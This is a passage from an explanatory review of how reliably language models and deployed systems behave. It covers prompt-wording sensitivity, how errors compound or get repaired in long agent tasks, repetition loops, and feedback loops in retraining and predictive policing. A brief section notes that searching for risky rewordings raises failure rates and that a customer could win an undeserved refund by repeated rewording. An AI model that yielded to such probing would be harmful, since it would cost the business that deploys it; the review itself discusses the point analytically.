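If the retailer's assistant were this sensitive, rephrasing its 50,000 daily refund requests would change the decision for 6,500 customers, but the number of correct decisions would change by only 500. Similarly, the space Salinas and Morstatter added changed more than 500 answers but lowered accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 points, a net loss of 11 to 22 correct answers.

The 23% figure can include changes between a wrong answer and no answer, because factual questions could also be graded "not attempted". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of questions, but it was right on only 9.1% before rewording and 6.8% after. Even if it got no question right both times, only 15.9% of questions could have gained or lost a right answer. The other changes, on at least 5.9% of questions, must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

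Wrong answers were often confined to a minority of the wordings. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original form and 89.7% on average across all the wordings, but its most common answer was right for 93.6% of the problems. A company could therefore ask a model the same question in several wordings and use the most common answer, at several times the cost. Using only the most accurate prompt is cheaper but does not guarantee stable answers. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often Llama 3 70B's answers changed when it worked on medical records.

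### Newer models

The steadiest results come from reasoning models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another described the model as an expert tutor and prescribed a method, and a third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference either. GPT-5 was wrong on 1.2% of the questions with one prompt and 1.4% with another, so at most 2.6% of its answers can have changed between right and wrong across those two prompts. A small model in the same study, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, also had a fairly steady average, between 56.6% and 57.9%, but with scores in that range, many answers could have changed without moving the average much.

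Rewording also had little measurable effect on averages in two studies of other tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 decision questions and reworded versions of them, and found no statistically reliable shift in what the models chose to attend to first. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording an agent's instructions for using its tools changed accuracy by at most 1.95 points, in no consistent direction. Neither result shows how many individual answers changed.

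In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 1,000 work tasks by how exposed they are to automation, first with the original instructions and then with three rewordings. Between 11% and 16% of the tasks switched between "exposed" and "not exposed". On the finer scale of exposure, at least 96% stayed within one step of their original level. This would be expected if most of the tasks that switched were near the cutoff between the two labels.

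Models answer opinion questions less consistently than factual ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) varied the wording, layout and answer options of multiple-choice questions for four families of open models. They measured consistency as the share of variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question. It averaged 0.85 on questions with a correct answer and 0.79 on questions about politics and values. Some of this inconsistency would occur without any rewording. When *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked eight recent models the same questions about their view of the world, a model's answers disagreed with each other 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

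The newest models still respond strongly to wording on a creative task. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent a creature on another planet and scores how unfamiliar it is. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the original prompt, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher on two of the rewordings. However, the rewordings replaced the words for "creature" and "planet", and near-synonyms can suggest different things to imagine. Two rewordings raised both models' scores and two others lowered both, which fits that explanation better than random sensitivity to wording.

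Newer models may be more sensitive to wording in web search. *Position* (2026), a paper on efforts to influence which websites AI search tools cite, reworded 30 queries. The set of cited sites changed for 83% of the queries with GPT-5.4 and for all of them with Gemini-3-flash, but for only 13% with the older GPT-4o. A single added or dropped site counted as a change, so a model that cites more sites has more chances to register one. The answers may have agreed even when the cited sites differed.

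These tests differ too much from those of 2023 to give a rate of improvement. Even within one study, newer and larger models are not always steadier. On GSM8K, rewording lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.3 for GPT-4.1. The drop was 4.4 points for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 5.4 for the largest.

### Dates, option order and other context

Many services insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested whether this matters for questions that have nothing to do with dates. They ran nine open-weight models with every date in 2024 and kept everything else the same. The accuracy gap between the best and worst date reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 points on GSM8K, both for GPT-OSS-120B. No date was good or bad in general,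 since a date that raised one model's accuracy on a benchmark was as likely as not to lower another's.

Those gaps compare the best and worst days of a year, so the usual variation is much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on a broad knowledge test, the best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation across dates was only 0.78% of the average accuracy. It was also 0.78% across six wordings of the system prompt, 0.75% across five random orders of the answer options, and 0.61% across batch sizes.

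The effect also appeared in GPT-5.1, a commercial model from late 2025, with its reasoning switched off. Its accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points over one week. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each test twice per day and got the same score both times, so the day is the likely cause. The date mattered more when they had Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning. It changed some of the first tokens, and the later reasoning then diverged, much as an agent's runs do after an early difference.

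Kamal and colleagues found that shuffling the options caused by far the most inconsistency. Consistency was 0.41 after shuffling, compared with 0.91 for paraphrases and 0.93 for spelling mistakes. The low score may be partly another scoring artifact. They describe converting substituted labels, such as Roman numerals, back to the original options, but don't describe doing so for shuffled letters. If the score compared only letters, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent. Shuffling had only small effects in the other two studies, which is another reason to doubt the figure.

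Facts about the user enter the context the same way a date does, so an irrelevant one could also make the answers vary in no consistent direction. But a fact about a person also has meaning, which could push many answers in the same direction. If the retailer's assistant were less generous to customers who mention being students, the average refund would change too, and the date experiment provides no evidence on whether this happens.

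Evidence on conversation length is also thin. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists turn structure among the things that later models may be sensitive to, but only as a general observation. In the experiments with attention windows, sensitivity to tiny internal disturbances did not simply rise with more context, and the same may be true of longer conversations.

### Why a large internal change can matter less than a small one

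Rewording a question changes a model's internal values, and whether the answer changes depends on the direction of that change as well as its size. Similarly, a person standing 2 km east of a border that runs north to south can walk 10 km north and stay in the same country, but walking 3 km west takes them out of it.

In a model, the distance to the border is the lead, the score of the correct answer minus the score of its closest rival. For small changes,

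change in lead ≈ |g| × |δ| × cos θ

Here δ is the change in the internal values, |δ| is its size, g is the direction in which the lead rises fastest, |g| is the rate of that rise, and θ is the angle between δ and g. If |g| is 1 and the lead is 2, a change of size 10 at a right angle to g (cos θ = 0) leaves the lead at 2, but a change of size 3 directly against g (cos θ = −1) lowers it to −1, so the answer changes.

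Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested the effect of wording and context on two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. They rewrote each of 399 multiple-choice questions that Qwen had answered correctly in six ways, changing the sentence structure in some versions and adding distracting material in others. The answer became wrong in 193 of 2,394 cases, or 8%. Some rewrites may have altered the question, but an AI system later checked them, and the rate was about the same among those that passed.

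The size of the internal change helped predict these failures. Given one rewrite that failed and one that didn't, a score based on the original lead alone ranked the failing one as riskier 87% of the time. Adding the size of the internal change and how much it grew between two late layers raised this to about 95%.

The researchers then edited the model's internal values to test whether their direction mattered separately from their size. In 72 failed cases, they moved the values at one late layer halfway back towards those produced by the original wording, and 51% of the answers became correct. Random edits of the same size corrected about 3%, and random edits at right angles to the correction corrected about 2%. In another experiment, they kept the sizes fixed and exchanged only part of the direction between a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question. This corrected 33 of 44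 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for matched random changes. The reverse exchange made 34% of the successful cases fail, compared with about 1% for random changes.

Shrinking the internal change also did not reliably restore the answer. In Gemma, one set of edits reduced the difference at a later layer more than another set, but it corrected 3 of 96 failed cases, compared with 5 for the other.

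Hu and colleagues calculated each correction from the original wording of the question, which an operator wouldn't have when a customer's message arrives. They did not find a single dangerous direction that applies to every question. Failures also depended on the rest of the prompt. In a later experiment with Qwen, 32 rewrites caused a failure under at least one of four orders of the answer options. Of these, 28 did so under only one order, and none under all four. A list of risky phrasings would therefore be of limited use, because reordering the options can make the same phrasing harmless.

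### Ordinary wordings and searched-for ones

The 193 failures came from 93 of the 399 questions, so 8% of the rewrites failed, but 23% of the questions failed at least once. If every rewrite had carried the same independent 8% risk, about 40% of the questions would have failed at least once (1 − 0.92⁶). The failures were instead concentrated in a smaller group of fragile questions, some of which failed repeatedly.

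Searching for failures raises the rate further. Hu and colleagues used their prediction score to search for risky rewrites of 241 new questions without seeing the model's answers. Of the rewrites this search selected, 20% caused a wrong answer, compared with 2.5% of a group that the score rated low-risk. A best-to-worst spread also comes from a search, because it measures only the gap between the two extremes and usually widens as testers try more layouts or dates.

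The 20% figure would badly overestimate how often ordinary customers get a wrong answer because of their phrasing. But the rate for ordinary customers is a poor guide to whether someone can get a refund they aren't entitled to by repeatedly rewording the request. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64%.

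## Do early errors grow or get corrected in a long task?

To settle one complaint, the retailer's assistant may need to find the order, check the delivery record, apply the returns policy and work out a refund. If it opens the wrong order at the start, the customer gets the wrong refund even if the assistant does every later step correctly. Two runs that differ from an early token onwards can both turn out well, but an uncorrected error spoils the result. Language models correct some of their errors, but an error that stays in the context can also cause new ones. The data on long tasks don't yet show which effect is stronger.

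### If one mistake is enough

Suppose that each step fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that nothing ever repairs a failure. The chance of completing n steps is then

success = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%, and for 500 steps it is less than 1%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in 2023, in slides for a debate at New York University. One slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.

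Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Solving the formula for n gives the longest task that a model can complete with a required success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

For a task success rate of 50%, an error rate of 1% per step allows 69 steps, and an error rate of 0.1% allows 693. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. If an update instead raised the error rate from 1% to 2%, the feasible length would fall from 69 steps to 34.

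### If mistakes can be repaired

Now suppose that a run in error has a probability r of getting back on track at each step. If x is the probability of being in error at one step, the probability at the next step is

next x = x(1 − r) + (1 − x)p

The first term covers errors that remain and the second covers new ones. The value of x stops changing when new errors balance repairs, or (1 − x)p = xr, which gives x = p/(p + r). With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, the run spends about 5% of its time in error over many steps. Each step multiplies the gap between x and this long-run value by 1 − p − r = 0.79, so the effect of an early error fades quickly.

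| Steps | Without repair: chance of no error so far | With repair: chance of being right at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |

In both models, 63% of the 100-step runs contain at least one error. All of those runs fail without repair, but most end up right with it. So when a tester runs the same kind of task at several lengths, the success rate should keep falling by the same factor with each added step if errors aren't repaired, and level off if they are.

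A more direct test is to plant an error in the middle of a run and see whether the run recovers. A test that marks a run as failed at its first mistake can't show whether the run later corrects it. The tester should also score each step on whether it is correct given the earlier result it uses, because inherited and new errors look the same in the final answer.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out their reasoning.

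All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy per turn would complete 69 turns without an error in half of its runs. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

The decline could have come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model made a new mistake, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation will tend to follow a text full of errors with another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect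 at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. The compounding formula assumes that steps fail independently, and for these models they don't. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because the effect starts only after a first mistake, but a run that can recover would spend more of its time in error than p/(p + r) predicts.

Earlier errors no longer caused new ones when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. The accuracy measure covers only the latest update, which counts as correct even if the previous total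 was wrong, so the result does not show that the models went back and corrected their old errors.

Reasoning also lengthened the task a model could complete in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one in 540. These models are from 2025, and keeping a running total is much simpler than most work companies give agents.

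The researchers looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading other people's notes on failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% for online shopping and 48% for simulated household tasks. They concede that such judgements are subjective. A collection of failures also can't show how often agents make a mistake and recover.

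### Instructions that arrive in pieces

An early error can also be a guess about something the user hasn't mentioned yet. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, the user first asked only how long a boy would need to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user explained how many snowballs the boy could make per hour, how many he wanted and how fast they melted.

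The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They ran each instruction ten times in each format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Splitting an instruction across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average, compared with giving the full instruction at once. When a single message listed all the pieces, the models kept 95% of their full-instruction performance, so rewording the instruction to split it explains little of the drop.

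The models mainly became less reliable. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a complete answer too early and then stick to it when new information arrived. The gap was still around 30 points with the temperature set to 0 for both the model and the simulated user.

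In another experiment, the earlier conversation lowered models' scores even after the user restated the full instruction. GPT-4o scored 59% when the instruction arrived in pieces, 77% when the user also restated all the pieces in a final message, and 91% when the same list opened a new conversation. In the last two cases the model had all the information before its final attempt, so the 14-point difference must come from what was already in the context. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was 18 points.

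Writing out reasoning did not help here. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their single-message performance, much like the others. Unlike in the running-total task, the model did not get everything it needed in each turn and had to wait or ask. Laban and Hayashi point out that the reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their instructions did not encourage them to ask for missing details. The retailer could reduce the problem by telling its assistant to ask for the order number and the reason for the return before proposing anything.

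### Failures per minute of human work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to more realistic work. He used data from METR, which tests AI systems, on how often agents completed 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how long the same tasks took people. A model with a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a person fitted the data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, meaning that its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 59 minutes, so it should succeed a quarter of the time on tasks that take 118 minutes.

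The same rule predicts how much shorter a task must be for a higher success rate. For 80%, the length is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. For 99%, the task would have to take a person less than a minute. Ord read the rule's fit to the data as indirect evidence that a long task consists of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant risk predicts, from about half on tasks of an hour and a half to just over 20% at 12 hours.

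The results in METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), fit the half-life model less well. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time, while a constant risk of failure implies a factor of about three. METR's researchers also read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much more often instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. The agents still struggled when their surroundings gave no clear feedback.

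In February 2026, Ord changed his view and concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the data can't support this conclusion either, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%, and that this risk never changes during a task. The average success rate is then 63% for tasks of 10 steps, 47% for 20 and 39% for 30. The rate falls by about a quarter from 10 to 20 steps but only a sixth from 20 to 30, which makes it look as if agents get safer as they go along. The fall slows because agents fail nearly all the longer tasks with a 10% risk, so most of the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that the same kind of curve can appear even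 if the risk rises during each task.

Running the same task twice can show whether risk changes during a task. Two runs of a 10-step task contain 20 steps, but none comes after the tenth position. If the risk per step is constant within each task, both runs should succeed exactly as often as a single run of a 20-step task. In the example, that is the average of 0.904² and 0.349², or 47%, which matches the success rate for 20 steps. If risk rises during a task, both short runs succeed more often than one long run because they avoid the riskier later steps, and if risk falls, they both succeed less often.

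Zhao applied this test to two sets of METR's data and found no model whose results clearly indicated a falling risk. The results were evidence against a constant or falling risk for the five strongest models in the older set, including o3 and GPT-5, and for three of five models in the newer set. But when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, there was no such evidence for any of the ten strongest models.

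These results assume that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and that a two-hour task is just a longer version of a one-hour task. The data can't confirm either assumption. If a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, errors will appear to build up in the test even when they don't. To settle whether they do, Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths, many times each, and planting errors along the way. Sinha and colleagues did much of this with their running total, but realistic tasks are harder to lengthen without changing their difficulty.

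### Text that keeps repeating itself

An error can persist because it stays in the context, as in the repetition loops GPT-2 produces at temperature 0. Such a loop is an attractor, but unlike an ordinary one, it becomes harder to escape the longer the model stays in it.

At a temperature T above 0, the model can leave the loop by choosing another token. If there is only one rival, and the repeated token's score is higher by Δ, the chance of leaving at that point is

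1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

In GPT-2's loops, the lead grew from 0.36 to 2.33. At a temperature of 0.5, that would cut the chance of leaving the loop at its weakest point from 33% to about 1%. Farid found that the lead typically levelled off at around 4.2, which would lower the chance to about 0.02%. So randomness would eventually end any loop, but perhaps not before the reply reaches its maximum length. The final lead also grew with model size in the Pythia family of open models, from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at one billion.

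A higher temperature makes loops easier to escape, but it also makes the text more random. In GPT-2, 68% of texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3. None did at 0.9, but much of the text was incoherent. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82% at a temperature of 0.8 and was below 25% at 0.6 and 0.9. Farid judged coherence by how much a text repeated itself and how improbable it was under another model. These measures are only a rough guide to whether a text makes sense.

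Farid also tried adding randomness only when it seemed necessary:

- Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut the share of looping texts at 0.3 from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive.
- Going back to the first token of the loop and choosing again removed all exact loops at 0.5, but left 91% of the texts repetitive.
- Adjusting the temperature continuously produced 21% to 83% coherent texts, depending on the version, which was no real improvement on 82% for the best fixed temperature.

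Farid argues that the context keeps the model repeating itself, while these methods change only the choice of the next token. This fits the first method well, since raising the temperature leaves the repeated passages in the context. It fits the second less well, because going back deletes the loop. The earlier text may already have favoured repetition, or a temperature of 0.5 may be too low for GPT-2. Farid suggests editing the model's stored context or its internal values instead, but hasn't tested either.

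A small experiment with a reasoning model had a similar result. Qwen3-0.6B solved 11 of 18 school math problems at its recommended temperature of 0.6, but only 5 at 0.2 and 4 at 1.0. At 0.2 it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, though never repeating itself exactly, and it reached its 1,024-token limit on 13 problems. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be chance, and a larger model with a higher token limit might get past the repeated step.

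### What makes repair more likely

An agent can correct an error only if it finds out about it. After the retailer's assistant books a return, for example, it can reread the order record and compare the item with the customer's message. If the error rate were 1% per step and checks like this raised the recovery rate from 5% to 50% per step, the share of time the agent spends in error would fall from 17% to 2%.

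The check has to be more reliable than the work it checks. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first but failed sooner, because the checking used up their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Checking with a calculator or a database lookup avoids those mistakes.

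Detecting an error helps little if the step can't be undone. Suppose one error in ten is irreversible, such as a refund paid to the wrong person or a message that another system has already acted on. With a total error rate of 1%, the risk of an irreversible error is 0.1% per step, and the compounding formula applies to that risk however well other errors are repaired. About 90% of runs would avoid an irreversible error over 100 steps, but only 37% would over 1,000. The retailer could have the assistant prepare refunds during the conversation and pay them only after a final check.

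A fresh context removes old mistakes that might cause new ones, which is why GPT-4o did much better when it received the full list at the start of a new conversation. Sinha and colleagues got a similar benefit by showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns. Dropping earlier turns works for a running total, because the model needs only the latest total and the next number, but a customer's case may depend on a detail from the first message.

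Starting a new conversation can also preserve an error. If the assistant has opened the wrong order and puts that order's number in its summary, the new conversation begins with the same mistake but without the messages that could have exposed it. The assistant should therefore ask the customer to confirm the order before starting again.

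## What happens when a system's outputs shape its later inputs?

A deployed system can influence both the rest of its reply and data that reach it weeks later. Suppose the retailer's staff check only refund requests with high fraud scores, and the retailer retrains the scoring model every month on the fraud they find. Each new version then learns mainly about the kinds of customer that the previous version flagged. In a feedback loop like this, a small early difference can fade, persist or grow, depending mainly on how strongly one round of outputs affects the next round of data.

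### Retraining on a world the model has changed

A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. When predictions become outdated, banks usually retrain the model on recent loans, but the previous model's predictions have already affected those loans.

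In the simplest case, the model predicts a single number, and

outcome = m + a × prediction

Here m is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction, and a is the strength of the feedback. If the bank wants to minimize squared error, the best new prediction is the average outcome that followed the old one. Suppose m is 4% and a is 0.5. A first prediction of 4% leads to a default rate of 6%. The retrained model predicts 6%, which leads to 7%, and further retraining brings both numbers closer to m/(1 − a), or 8%. A prediction of 8% is correct, but half of the defaults result from the prediction itself.

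If two banks start with different predictions, each retraining multiplies the gap between them by a, because m cancels out of the difference. After ten rounds, a gap of 1 percentage point shrinks to about 0.001 if a is 0.5 and grows to about 6.2 if a is 1.2. The growth in the second case matches the Lyapunov formula with λ equal to ln 1.2, but it has to stop eventually because a default rate can't exceed 100%. The feedback can also be negative. A forecast of heavy traffic may persuade drivers to take another road, which leads to light traffic and then to a forecast of light traffic. If a is between −1 and 0, these swings die out.

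Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models with many parameters. Each retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most

ε × β / γ

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss, the penalty for errors that training minimizes. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature, which must be above zero so that the loss has a single lowest point. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. In the bank example, β and γ are equal and ε is the absolute value of a, so the condition holds when a is between −1 and 1.

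Retraining can fail to settle if any one of these assumptions is false. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. The predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, because the outcome jumps at ½.

A stable prediction doesn't always have the smallest error either. In another of the paper's examples, with specific numbers filled in, an event happens to 70% of a group if the model predicts 50%, and each point added to the prediction raises the true rate by 0.2 points. Retraining settles at 75%, where the prediction and the true rate agree. Predicting 83.3% would be too high, since the true rate would be 76.7%, but it would lower the mean squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The error falls because the exaggerated prediction makes people's outcomes more alike and so easier to predict. A company that chose its models purely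 by accuracy could therefore end up pushing people towards the outcomes it predicts.

The theorem does not establish how strong the feedback is in any real bank. Perdomo and colleagues tested it on a simulated lender, using real credit data but inventing the applicants' reactions. They also assume that a given model always has the same effect on the world, whatever models came before it.

### Pólya's urn

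Past outputs continue to affect many systems because old records stay in the data. The standard model for this is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour and repeats this many times. The first draw changes red's share from a half to either two-thirds or one-third. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a draw changes the share by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The share therefore settles at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws. Every final share is equally likely, and in 40% of urns one colour ends up with more than 80% of the balls.

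Early draws matter less if the urn starts with more balls. With 100 of each colour, red's final share is between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

An early lead in this urn lasts, but on average it doesn't grow. After a first red draw, red has two-thirds of the balls, and its expected final share is also two-thirds. The lead would grow on average only if one colour had some further advantage, even a small one.

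### Where the police look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to model software that sends police patrols to places with many recorded crimes. Each day, one officer visits one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to their recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to the record, just as a ball of that area's colour is added to the urn. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded that day.

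If two areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols between them settles at a random value, and the records never show that the rates are equal. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area, even though it has only 52% of the crime.

But that can take a very long time. If both areas start with one recorded crime and we ignore chance, the second area's count is always the first area's count raised to the power of 1.1. When the first area has 1,000 recorded crimes, the second has about 2,000 and gets two-thirds of the patrols. At one visit a day, this takes 77 years. The loop runs faster if the areas differ more, each visit turns up more crimes, or the software discards old records so that new ones count for more.

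Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, had already studied such a loop with data from Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime raises the risk of more crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Oakland's police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although health surveys suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

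This first result shows the software passing on a large existing bias. A second simulation, designed to look for amplification, had the police record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. The predicted crime rate in those places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows that the loop can work this way but not how strong it is in a real city.

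One objection to the study was that PredPol doesn't predict drug crimes. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the study used drug crimes because health surveys provide an independent comparison, and that the argument applies to any police records. She added that the feedback loop would make the data unrepresentative even if they started out representative.

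Ensign and colleagues took their crime rates from the same Oakland data. One neighbourhood had an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day and another had 2.82, so 56.7% of the patrols should have gone to the first. In a simulation of 1,000 days, where each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first neighbourhood.

Crimes that residents report reduce the error because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. When reported crimes had the same weight as those that officers discovered, the patrols still settled at the wrong split, but by the paper's formula the first neighbourhood's share would be about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report a crime.

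The researchers' correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover. Suppose that area A gets 90 of 100 patrols and area B gets 10, and that officers find a crime on 10% of patrols in each area. They find nine crimes in A and one in B. The software then keeps each crime from A with a probability of 10%, B's share of the patrols, and each crime from B with a probability of 90%, A's share. On average this leaves 0.9 crimes from each area, so the records correctly show equal rates.

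They also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, simulating 300 years for each pair of neighbourhoods. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right split. The correction kept them around the right split, though they were still noisy. It assumes that officers who visit an area find crimes in proportion to the true rate, so it can't remove the bias that arises if officers search more thoroughly in one area. It also discards data, leaving only 1.8 of the ten crimes in the example. The retailer could avoid discarding data by having its staff check a small random sample of refund requests, whatever their fraud score.

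### Evidence from real patrols

The news organization The Markup (2021) found few independent studies of policing software, because the companies had not published their raw data. The main randomized evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 target areas, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the day's method picked at random. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had roughly twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

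The trial is reassuring about the immediate effect of switching from an analyst to an algorithm, but it can't rule out a slow feedback loop. Police used both kinds of map in the same divisions on randomly assigned days, so any bias that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The algorithm also used records of burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues warn that using data on arrests or discretionary offences might produce worse results. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the researchers were PredPol's founders.

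Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured how patrols change the records that later predictions depend on. An American jurisdiction with more than a million people changed the list of crimes PredPol used to choose its target areas. The software kept calculating the old target areas in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra police attention. For every 1,000 target areas per shift, serious property and violent crimes fell by about 3, or nearly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5, roughly doubling, and there were weaker signs that traffic incidents increased.

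The same patrols can produce negative feedback for one type of crime and positive feedback for another. If every event counted equally, the target areas in this jurisdiction would have had fewer records than before, and their predicted risk would have fallen. Traffic offences are more likely to produce a self-reinforcing loop, because they rarely enter the records unless an officer sees them. Jabri did not follow the loop through successive predictions and had no data on where officers actually went.

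Jabri also found a racial disparity that did not depend on retraining the system. In the target areas, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not measurably among Black people. The Los Angeles result does not necessarily conflict with this, because that trial compared two ways of choosing target areas, while Jabri compared target areas with similar areas that weren't targeted.

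A prediction about a person can also change that person's record. In 2013, Chicago piloted a list of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence, and those on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting. *Predictions put into practice* suggests that officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, a later model trained on those arrests would make the original list look more accurate than it was.

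### The same songs in parallel worlds

Nobody can rerun a city's history to see how its patrols would have developed after a different first week. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem in a 2006 experiment with an online music market. They randomly assigned visitors to separate copies of the site, all offering the same little-known songs. Visitors could see how often earlier visitors to their own copy had downloaded each song. Another group saw no download counts, and its choices served as a measure of each song's appeal.

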